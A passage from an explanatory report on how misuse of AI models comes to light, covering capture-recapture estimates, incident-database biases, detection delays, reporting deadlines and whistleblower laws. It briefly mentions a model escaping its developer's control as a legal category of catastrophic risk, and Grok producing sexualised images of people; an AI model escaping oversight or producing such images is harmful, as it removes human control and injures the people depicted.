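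To get a meaningful percentage of misuse first found from outside, researchers would need a random sample of all misuse, including cases nobody has found. No complete list of cases exists, so they would have to estimate the total number.

### Estimating the misuse that nobody has found

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. In the method called *capture-recapture*, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 15% of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 15% of all the fish in the lake.

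The same reasoning can work with two lists of misuse. Suppose that providers list 40 cases, outsiders list 60, and six cases are on both lists. Outsiders have found six of the providers' 40 cases, or 15%. If they are equally good at finding every other case, their 60 cases are also about 15% of the total:

- Estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 6 = 400
- Known cases = 40 + 60 − 6 = 94
- Cases that nobody has found = 400 − 94 = 306

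Outsiders would then have found 64% of the known cases, but only 15% of all cases. The share of known cases they found *first* might be below 64%. If providers had found all six shared cases before outsiders did, that share would be 54 of 94, or 57%.

The estimate of 400 depends on assumptions, most of which would not hold for AI misuse. One is that the two sides work independently, so that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. But the two sides exchange information. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam group because of WhatsApp's tip. In the other direction, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers one of OpenAI's threat reports, so a database built from news articles may list that report's cases even if no outsider had found them.

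Tips make the estimate too low. Suppose that four of the six shared cases are on the providers' list only because outsiders reported them. Without those tips, providers would have found 36 cases, two of which outsiders also found. The estimate would then be 36 × 60 ÷ 2 = 1,080, not 400.

The estimate is too high when providers and outsiders tend to find different kinds of misuse. Suppose there are 400 cases, of which 200 are propaganda campaigns and 200 are image abuse. Providers, who can read the prompts, find 36 of the propaganda campaigns but only four cases of image abuse. Outsiders, who see what appears in public, find six propaganda campaigns and 54 cases of image abuse. If chance alone decides which cases they share, they will share about one of each type. The estimate would then be 40 × 60 ÷ 2 = 1,200, three times the true number.

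Separate estimates for each type would help in principle, but each would depend on a single shared case. If two propaganda campaigns happened to be shared instead of one, the estimate for that type would halve.

Some cases also attract everyone's attention. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a viral, shocking answer from an American chatbot is much more likely to enter a public database than a slow, diffuse harm. If providers also tend to notice the most conspicuous cases, the lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The effects of tips, shared attention and different specialities on the estimate could partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

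A more basic limit is that capture-recapture can allow for cases that both sides happened to miss, but not for cases that neither had any chance of finding. If another 1,000 fraudsters ran open-weight models on their own computers and never left a trace that anyone connected with AI, they would appear on neither list, and the estimate would still be 400.

Researchers would also have to recognise when two entries describe the same case. Threat reports often withhold the names of victims, as Anthropic's did for the Chinese espionage campaign. If researchers overlooked two of the six matches, their estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Databases also define incidents differently. Allmendinger and colleagues had to decide, for example, whether a harmful event and a later lawsuit about it were one incident or two. (They counted one.)

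Even if all the assumptions held, six shared cases would be too few for a precise estimate. With lists of 40 and 60 cases, an overlap of six would be fairly unsurprising for any true total between about 200 and 1,000.

### Evidence from fraud and computer security

Fraud and hacking investigators have long recorded how their cases came to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded an organisation they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of them, the same share as in 2024. Internal audits found 15%, and reviews by managers found 13%.

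Employees provided 55% of the tips, while customers, suppliers, competitors and other external sources provided 34%. Since tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, this suggests that employees' tips uncovered roughly 24% of all the frauds and external tips about 15%.

The comparison with AI is loose because the organisations in the survey were the victims. They had a direct reason to look for the fraud, and their employees had a reason to report a colleague who was stealing. An AI provider usually loses nothing when a customer uses its model to defraud someone else, but it may have a record of every prompt. It is therefore hard to say whether the outside share for AI misuse should be higher or lower than 15%. The survey is also not a random sample, because fraud examiners chose which cases to submit.

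Computer security offers a comparison with more outside detection. When hackers break into a company, its own staff may notice, someone else may warn it, or the hackers may announce themselves in order to demand money. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes how this happened in the attacks that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025:

| Who first alerted the victim | All attacks, 2024 | All attacks, 2025 | Ransomware attacks, 2025 |
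|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

The outside share fell by nine percentage points in one year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the rise in internal detection to companies getting better at seeing what happens on their own networks, although changes in the mix of clients and attacks could also affect the figures. The outside share also differs greatly by type of attack. Ransomware gangs, for example, have to reveal themselves to demand payment for the files they lock. A single average would hide this difference, and an average for AI misuse would hide even larger ones.

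These figures concern the victims of hacking, not the companies whose tools the hackers used. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, and says the vast majority of successful break-ins still resulted from human and systemic failures. Mandiant's 34% is therefore not an estimate of how often outsiders discover that someone has used Claude or ChatGPT for hacking.

The most careful study of who exposes wrongdoing by companies is by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each. In about 30% of the cases, the company's own management or board had brought the matter to light, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The researchers then divided up the remaining 152:

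- Employees exposed 17%.
- The media exposed 13%.
- Industry regulators, such as those for health or energy, exposed another 13%.
- Auditors exposed about 10%.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of financial markets, exposed 7%.

The media exposed about 9% of all 216 cases. But journalists were more important in the largest frauds. When the researchers weighted the 152 cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. The researchers suggest this is because a big scandal does more for a journalist's career. If AI misuse is similar, a simple count of cases would understate how much journalists contribute.

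Dyck and colleagues were much stricter than Hadan and colleagues about crediting the press. They credited it only if reporters had dug up the story themselves and had not attributed it to a particular source, named or anonymous. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud at the energy company Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media labelled the whistleblower, because the newspaper had already started the scandal.

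This rule would change several answers in the table of AI cases. The Azure, Tumbler Ridge and GoLaxy articles all relied on people with inside knowledge, in GoLaxy's case through leaked papers. Dyck and colleagues would probably credit those sources, whereas Hadan and colleagues would credit the media or the researchers who published the material. The share of misuse that journalists find therefore depends heavily on whether we credit them or their sources.

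Like the AI databases, the corporate fraud study misses cases that companies catch early and deal with quietly, because those cases never reach the newspapers. Dyck and colleagues write that their figures must greatly underestimate how many frauds companies prevent or correct themselves.

The same researchers later found a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023). Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after auditing Enron. Its former clients then faced much more scrutiny, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to come out. If, for example, ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at one company in 100 and intense scrutiny exposes it at three in 100, ordinary scrutiny misses at least two thirds of the fraud. Dyck and colleagues concluded that about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal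 times, though their estimates ranged from 29% to 52% depending on what they counted as fraud.

An AI provider could try something similar by rechecking a random sample of old conversations, if it still had them, with a much better classifier and more human reviewers. Comparing the results with what it had caught at the time would show roughly how much it had missed. Unlike capture-recapture, this would not require a list from outsiders. But it would cover only that company's users, and it would not show how much of the missed misuse someone else had found.

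### What share the evidence supports, by type of misuse

For some types of AI misuse, this evidence shows roughly who usually notices first, but it doesn't support an estimate of the percentage of all misuse that is first found from outside.

Outsiders are probably the first to notice most known cases of sexualised or faked images posted in public. Victims and other users can see the picture as soon as it appears, as they did with Grok. This is partly a selection effect again, because a picture that a provider's filter blocks never becomes a known case. For images from private nudify apps, there is no basis for estimating, even roughly, the share that outsiders find first.

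For influence operations and scams, the best evidence is OpenAI's reports, in which at least three of 28 cases (11%) began with a tip from another company. The share first found from outside also depends on what counts as finding misuse. If recognising the fraud is enough, victims and bystanders probably come first in many cases, because a person who receives a scam message may recognise it long before the provider investigates. The provider has a large advantage if the finder has to recognise that a criminal used a particular model.

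The record on hacking is more mixed. Anthropic found the Chinese espionage campaign, while security firms and other researchers found several others by examining servers the attackers had used. Each side has found serious campaigns that the other had not reported, but too few cases are public, with too little information about who noticed first, to estimate the percentage that outsiders found first. Mandiant's experience suggests that any such figure could change considerably within a year.

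When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can see the misuse, so the share of detected misuse found from outside is 100% by definition. That figure doesn't measure how much of the misuse is detected at all. Surveillance by a powerful customer on a cloud platform is similar in practice if the provider has promised not to look inside the customer's files. The Azure archive became public through people with inside knowledge, but one case doesn't reveal how many similar archives remain unknown.

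Private conversations with a chatbot are at the other extreme. Only the provider can notice anything wrong in them, unless users show them to someone or an investigator later obtains them. Outsiders are probably the first to detect almost none of this misuse, even though the public may learn about a case only from a newspaper, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

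## What outside detection misses and how late it comes

Public incident databases leave out many cases besides those that providers handle quietly. Two of the largest, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather their cases in very different ways.

### How two databases gather cases

The AIID depends largely on what a hundred or so people read and send in. Mengesha and colleagues report in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most submissions were news articles, with some legal filings, academic articles and social media posts. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. Human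 editors check the submissions and group reports of the same event, and the resulting list has 1,460 incidents.

The OECD monitor is mostly automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. But it processes news in four-day windows, so articles about the same event may become separate entries if they are published more than four days apart. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular incidents.

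Duplicates and general articles can greatly inflate the counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

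The same search shows how much the databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 2.4 million conversations fitted their description in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They based this on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The estimate is rough, and most of these conversations probably led to no injury that a newspaper could report. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the databases contain only a tiny fraction of the cases. These were chatbot failures rather than misuse by customers, but misuse in a private conversation would be just as hard for an outsider to see.

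### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of six filters:

- **Detection:** The harm occurs in a way that someone could notice.
- **Attribution:** Someone recognises that AI was involved. A person who loses money to a scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages.
- **Recording:** Someone makes a record, and it survives. On X, most of the requests for bikini pictures that Reuters counted had disappeared within 90 minutes.
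- **Disclosure:** The record reaches someone who reports it. The Tumbler Ridge case was stuck at this filter for eight months.
- **Capture:** The database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose an American chatbot gives 1,000 shocking answers in English, and a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English unfairly turns down 1,000 people because of their postcodes. The table uses invented pass rates. Each rate is the share of the cases reaching a filter that get through it.

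| Filter | Chatbot answers: pass rate | Cases left | Credit decisions: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 95% | 855 | 50% | 250 |
| Recording | 95% | 812 | 60% | 150 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 650 | 40% | 60 |
| Capture | 90% | 585 | 50% | 30 |
| Scope | 95% | 556 | 80% | 24 |

The chatbot's pass rate is at most twice the credit model's at every filter, yet the database ends up with 23 times as many chatbot cases as credit model cases. Even if the credit model had harmed 10,000 people, only 240 cases would reach the database, fewer than half the number of chatbot cases.

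Improving the database alone would not help much. If it included every published report about the credit model, the number of entries would rise from 24 to 48. Most of the cases were never published because the applicants did not know why the lender had turned them down, or knew but had nobody to tell.

Deliberate misuse is especially hard to count because the people responsible try to hide it. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

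### What gets too much attention, and what gets too little

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based database with nearly complete records, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents a month and had none in 54% of months. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

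The comparison is imperfect because the AIID also includes accidents outside California and does not try to list every minor collision. It may therefore contain most of the serious crashes, but its monthly totals are a poor measure of how many collisions there were.

Most harms have no compulsory reports to compare with, so researchers have to use the kinds of cases they find to judge what is missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. About 86% came from the OECD monitor, and the rest from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository.

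A third of the incidents (447) involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, while only 79 (6%) mainly involved addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn that this shows which harms become public, not which are most common. When a pupil passes around a fake nude picture of a classmate, there is a victim, witnesses and often a police investigation, but a child's slow development of dependence on a chatbot may never involve a single reportable event.

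The three databases rely mostly on English-language sources. The researchers did not record where each incident took place, so they could not measure how much this skews the data. None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account, because each became public through someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit. The researchers also did not record who brought each incident to light, but they recommend doing so in future. They argue that if most cases come from investigative journalists, that would itself be a problem, because society would be depending on a small number of specialised reporters.

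Changes in public attention also affect trends in reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes two opposite effects on the AIID. People report more incidents when AI is in the news, but as AI becomes routine, each incident becomes less newsworthy. A chatbot's mistake that made headlines in 2023 may go unmentioned in 2025. The researchers suspect the second effect is much stronger.

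Between 2023 and 2025, incidents in the AIID that involved generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell by about 91%. This could mean that AI became safer to use, that people reported a smaller share of incidents, or both. Underreporting could explain the whole decline only if the reported share fell more than tenfold in two years, which seems unlikely. A smaller drop in reporting could still make the improvement look much bigger than it was.

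Who caused the harm matters too. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

### Companies that search more find more

Providers' records have a different bias, because they depend on how hard each company looks. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers committing fraud. One has a large team of investigators and bans 600 of these customers, while the other investigates little and bans 50. The published numbers would make the more careful company appear to have 12 times as much fraud.

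Changes at a single company can mislead in the same way. Anthropic sent no reports in 2023 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, according to Trout and colleagues. People may still have tried to misuse Claude in this way that year. At OpenAI, an index of enforcement actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of daily messages grew 5.8-fold. Misuse per message may have stayed about the same, or it may have fallen while OpenAI got better at finding it.

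Some of the actions in such statistics have little to do with misuse. In 2024, more than 80% of the actions OpenAI reported taking on its own initiative in the EU came from one automated removal of links to shared chats, after the company decided to drop the feature that made them discoverable. Trout and colleagues excluded the removal from their count because it would have dominated the total.

Threat reports are voluntary, and providers also choose which cases to describe in them. Even compulsory disclosures leave out much of the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' US investor filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation and surveillance.

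### False alarms and invented journalists

Outsiders sometimes report misuse that did not happen, or exaggerate its scale. Incident databases do not necessarily filter out these errors. The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", so an entry records an accusation but does not prove it.

A claim can also seem better supported each time someone repeats it. Abraham and colleagues describe how an AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The AIID gets most of its cases from news articles, so newspapers were partly reporting their own earlier coverage as research, though the underlying claim may well be right.

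Other people invent journalists to exploit readers' trust in the press. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper, written under the name of a freelance writer, Ervin B. Hoskins, that warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Hoskins was one of the seven authors invented for the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation posted more after the war began, when editors presumably had more use for such articles.

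Some publishers invent journalists to make money. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes the news site Futurism's investigation of a company run by three Australian brothers. The company had bought dozens of real news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with made-up credentials. After Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of the profiles and admitted that the names did not belong to real people. It then kept publishing AI-generated articles under generic bylines or the names of real people.

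Sources can also be fake. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) showed that a psychology expert who had appeared in several well-known publications did not exist.

Journalists found both of these fakes, apparently without access to any AI company's records. They can check whether a writer has ever met an editor, studied at the university in their biography or has any record from before last year. But these checks take time away from investigations. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes an influx of AI-written pitches to editors, including at science publications. Editors now have good reason to doubt that unknown freelancers are real, which makes it harder for a real freelancer with evidence of misuse to convince them.

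Forged documents could be more damaging, because leaks have been so important in exposing misuse by large organisations. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark used a chatbot to fake a leak for propaganda, and someone could do the same to frame a company. A forged memo might show managers agreeing to ignore a customer's surveillance programme.

Reporters can ask the organisation whether a document is real. Meta confirmed that its leaked chatbot rules were genuine, but GoLaxy's denial left outsiders with only indirect signs of whether its documents were. As forgeries become more common, organisations will find it easier to dismiss a genuine leak as fake. The Global Investigative Journalism Network similarly warns that fabricated news could leave the public less willing to believe real investigations.

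### How long misuse stays hidden

Checking documents and sources slows outside detection, but it is usually not the main cause of delay. The table divides the delay in the main cases into three stages. Where nobody has published the date of first detection, it gives the combined length of the first two stages.

| Case | Start to first detection | First detection to public disclosure | Public disclosure to company action |
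|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli phone-call archive on Azure | Unclear | Unclear; about three years for both stages | 50 days after the Guardian's article, or about seven months after AP's |
| Chinese espionage with Claude | Start date not published | About two months | Anthropic acted before disclosure |
| Hacking of Mexican government bodies | Unclear | Unclear; about two months for both stages | A day at most (Anthropic) |
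| Chinese police campaign | At least two years for the wider campaign | About three months | OpenAI acted by the time of disclosure |
| International Burke Institute | Unclear | Unclear; about 18 months for both stages | OpenAI acted by the time of disclosure |
| Bogus Bylines | About eight months for one of the false names | About seven months until OpenAI's report | OpenAI acted by the time of disclosure |
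| GoLaxy's propaganda system | Unclear | Unclear; about five years for both stages | No known action |
| Sexualised images by Grok on X | Days | None, because people complained in public | About eight days to the first limit and 14 to the broader one |
| Tumbler Ridge | Probably days | About eight months | Ban eight months before disclosure; new promises six days after |
| Rule-breaking chatbots in the GPT Store | Up to eight months | At least three months | Most removed before disclosure, within two weeks of a private warning |

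Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that Michael Harrison, one of the seven names in the Bogus Bylines operation, had already attracted attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. OpenAI was therefore probably not the first to notice every part of the operation, although it was the first to describe the whole network.

Providers that found misuse themselves usually acted before telling the public, so the third stage added no delay. When outsiders made the misuse public first, the companies that could act did so within two months of the decisive report. In the slowest cases, most of the delay came earlier. The 50 days between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's decision were only about 4% of the time the archive had existed. They still mattered, because Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings within days.

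Misuse that appears in public tends to come to light quickly. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day between an incident and its report. For self-driving cars, the mean was 170 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise a mean without affecting the median. The curve the researchers fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. The deepfake figure also leaves out every fake that only its maker saw.

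### Why the typical delay is probably longer

Known cases probably understate the typical delay, because they leave out the misuse that takes longest to find. Suppose that 100 fraudsters started using AI in January 2024, and that investigators find half of them after six months and the other half after five years. In December 2026, only the first 50 cases are known, and their average delay is six months. The true average for all 100 is 33 months, but nobody will be able to calculate it until 2029.

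The problem is worse for a new technology. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody can yet have discovered a case of its misuse that lasted five years. The five-year delay in the GoLaxy case was possible only because the company's work apparently began before ChatGPT existed.

To correct for late reports of incidents, Abraham and colleagues borrow *nowcasting* from epidemiologists, who use it when reports of an outbreak arrive late. If 40% of past incidents reached the database within a month, and 20 incidents from last month have arrived so far, the estimated total for the month is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. But researchers can calculate the 40% only from incidents that eventually reached the database, so the estimate leaves out incidents that never reach it.

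Investigators can also underestimate how long an operation stayed hidden if they date its start too late. OpenAI dated the Bogus Bylines articles from the earliest one it found, but there may have been others before that.

Newspapers' choice of cases may bias the record the other way, towards long delays, because a surveillance programme that ran for three years makes a better story than one that a company stopped in a week. The famous cases could therefore have taken longer to detect than the average known case, but that average still leaves out the undiscovered cases.

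### What a reporting deadline would change

The EU AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, depending on its severity. This is much shorter than the delays in the table, but the time limit starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Months or years can pass between the start of the harm and that point.

If the same deadline had applied to the Azure case, and Microsoft's leadership first learned of the archive from the Guardian, the company would have had until 21 August 2025 to report activity that had been going on since 2022. If employees in Israel had understood what was happening earlier, the deadline could have expired years before, but only someone willing to speak up could have revealed that they knew.

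Anthropic told the authorities about the Chinese espionage campaign during its ten-day investigation, which would have met a 15-day limit, but the public waited about two months. A legal deadline might not have shortened that wait. Allmendinger and colleagues note that companies must report on high-risk systems to the authorities, not the public.

A deadline for reporting actual harm would not have helped before the Tumbler Ridge attack either. OpenAI banned the user in June 2025, before anyone had been hurt, so it had no such harm to report.

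A 15-day reporting deadline can be too slow for fast-moving public misuse. If xAI had noticed the surge in sexualised images on 29 December and taken the full 15 days, it would have reported on 13 January. By then Grok had posted an estimated three million of them, and users, journalists and several governments had been complaining for more than a week. Abraham and colleagues propose a 24-hour limit for the most severe incidents, which would suit a case like this better.

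## Laws that protect insiders and give researchers access

Employees who report misuse that their company has missed or ignored can lose their jobs. Whistleblower laws reduce this risk by forbidding employers to retaliate, but each law protects only certain people reporting certain problems to certain recipients. Many known cases of AI misuse fall outside those limits.

Contracts can also keep insiders quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve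 any.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A cloud company that only rents out servers does not qualify as a frontier developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, though the number has probably grown since.

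SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. This means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
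- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

An insider could therefore be protected for reporting a customer who uses a model to design a biological weapon, but not for reporting one who directs a model to hack a hospital, however much damage the attack might do, because a person is directing it.

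SB 53 protects these employees if they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not if they go to a journalist. It does not protect contractors, who are likely to notice problems because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection.

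Other employees have to rely on an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers every industry. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53. If a frontier developer publishes a plan for detecting bioweapons misuse and then ignores it, any employee, even one in sales, can report this to the authorities. But section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or disclosures to the press either.

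The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. The attorney general can pass outside reports on to other authorities, and must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on dangers that don't break the law.

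An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. State fines for retaliation are at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public, including employees, will be able to report serious safety incidents to a new state office, which may review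 their reports but does not have to.

New York's general whistleblower law protects insiders, including contractors, who report substantial dangers to the public, and it does not require 50 potential victims. But it covers only the employer's own conduct, and it protects reports to managers and public bodies, not to the press.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. It also protects relatives who could face retaliation in their own jobs, which matters in the AI industry because couples often work for related companies. Each member state applies the directive through its own national law.

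The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The Act applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so reports of some misuse by customers are protected. For example, an insider could report a customer that scrapes faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database, which the Act bans. Ordinary fraud against individuals is not on the directive's list, even if the fraudster uses a chatbot.

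An insider can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The authority normally has three months to say what it is doing about the report, or six in complicated cases. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they have told an authority and seen no appropriate action in time. They are protected too if they have good reason to think that the public is in imminent danger, that the authority would not deal with the breach effectively, or that they would suffer retaliation for reporting to it.

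The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It is meant for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such models. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. Their protection against retaliation comes from the directive, not the tool. Since August 2026, the Office has had the power to demand documents from these companies and fine them. The tool is poorly suited to reporting most misuse by customers, because the Office mainly checks whether the model's provider has met its own duties.

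### The American federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. The amendment had not become law by late August.

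The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They could report it to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration. The amendment adds contractors. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the original bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

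The federal bill covers dangers from the use of AI, so it could apply to misuse by customers. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. SB 53 would not have helped them even if it had been in force, because the danger fell far below its threshold. Under the federal bill, they could have argued that the user posed a substantial and specific danger, though the company had concluded that she posed no imminent one. But the bill protects reports to American authorities, and the police who needed the warning were Canadian.

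Congress could also weaken the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has its own whistleblower section, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill would, for three years, restrict state laws on developing AI models. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state AI laws too. If California's safety duties disappeared, employees would lose their current protection for reporting breaches of them.

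| Law or tool | Contractors | Disclosure to the press | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with a biological weapon |
| California's Labor Code 1102.5 | No | No | Probably, if it breaks the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | No protection for whistleblowers | No protection for whistleblowers | No protection for whistleblowers |
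| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes, on certain conditions | Yes, if it breaks EU law in a listed area |
| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Yes | No, it leads only to the regulator | Rarely |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | In the amended version | No | Possibly, if the danger is substantial and specific |

### An engineer who suspects mass surveillance

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company notices that a foreign intelligence agency is storing millions of hours of audio on its servers and paying for software to transcribe it. She hasn't listened to any of the files, but she suspects that the agency is recording an entire population's phone calls, which the company's terms forbid.

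If the storage engineer works in California, SB 53 almost certainly does not protect her. Her employer may not be a frontier developer, and she is unlikely to be responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The law also does not count surveillance as a catastrophic risk. Even if the agency used the recordings to plan airstrikes that killed more than 50 people, SB 53 would not apply unless a model had also done one of the three things the law lists.

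Section 1102.5 might protect her, but only if she has reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking American federal, state or local law. Breaking the company's terms is not enough, and a foreign agency that records foreigners abroad may not be breaking any American law. Her position would be stronger if the recordings included people in California, where recording a confidential call generally requires everyone's consent. She could then tell her manager or the attorney general. If she gave documents to a reporter, neither law would protect her. She might use an internal channel like Microsoft's, but a company's promise not to retaliate would protect her less than a law would.

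An employee in Amsterdam can rely on the EU whistleblower directive because it covers data protection. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to a company that handles personal data at an office in the EU, even if the people whose data it handles live elsewhere. The employee could report the company to the Dutch data protection authority without first telling her manager. A contractor in the same office could do the same, but a contractor in California would have no protection under either state law.

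The engineer might still be wrong about the law. The GDPR makes the customer mostly responsible for deciding whether data use is lawful, and here the customer is a foreign agency that may be beyond the GDPR's reach. The cloud company has narrower duties, such as keeping data secure and warning a customer whose instructions appear to break the law. The Dutch authority's handling of The Rights Forum and Ekō's complaint about Microsoft may show how it interprets those duties. The directive protects the engineer even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe she was reporting a breach.

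If the authority took no appropriate action within three months, she could take the story to a newspaper. She might be able to do so immediately if she had good reason to fear that the agency would destroy or hide the evidence. Unit 8200's quick removal of its recordings suggests this fear would be reasonable, but she would have to persuade a court that it justified going to the press first.

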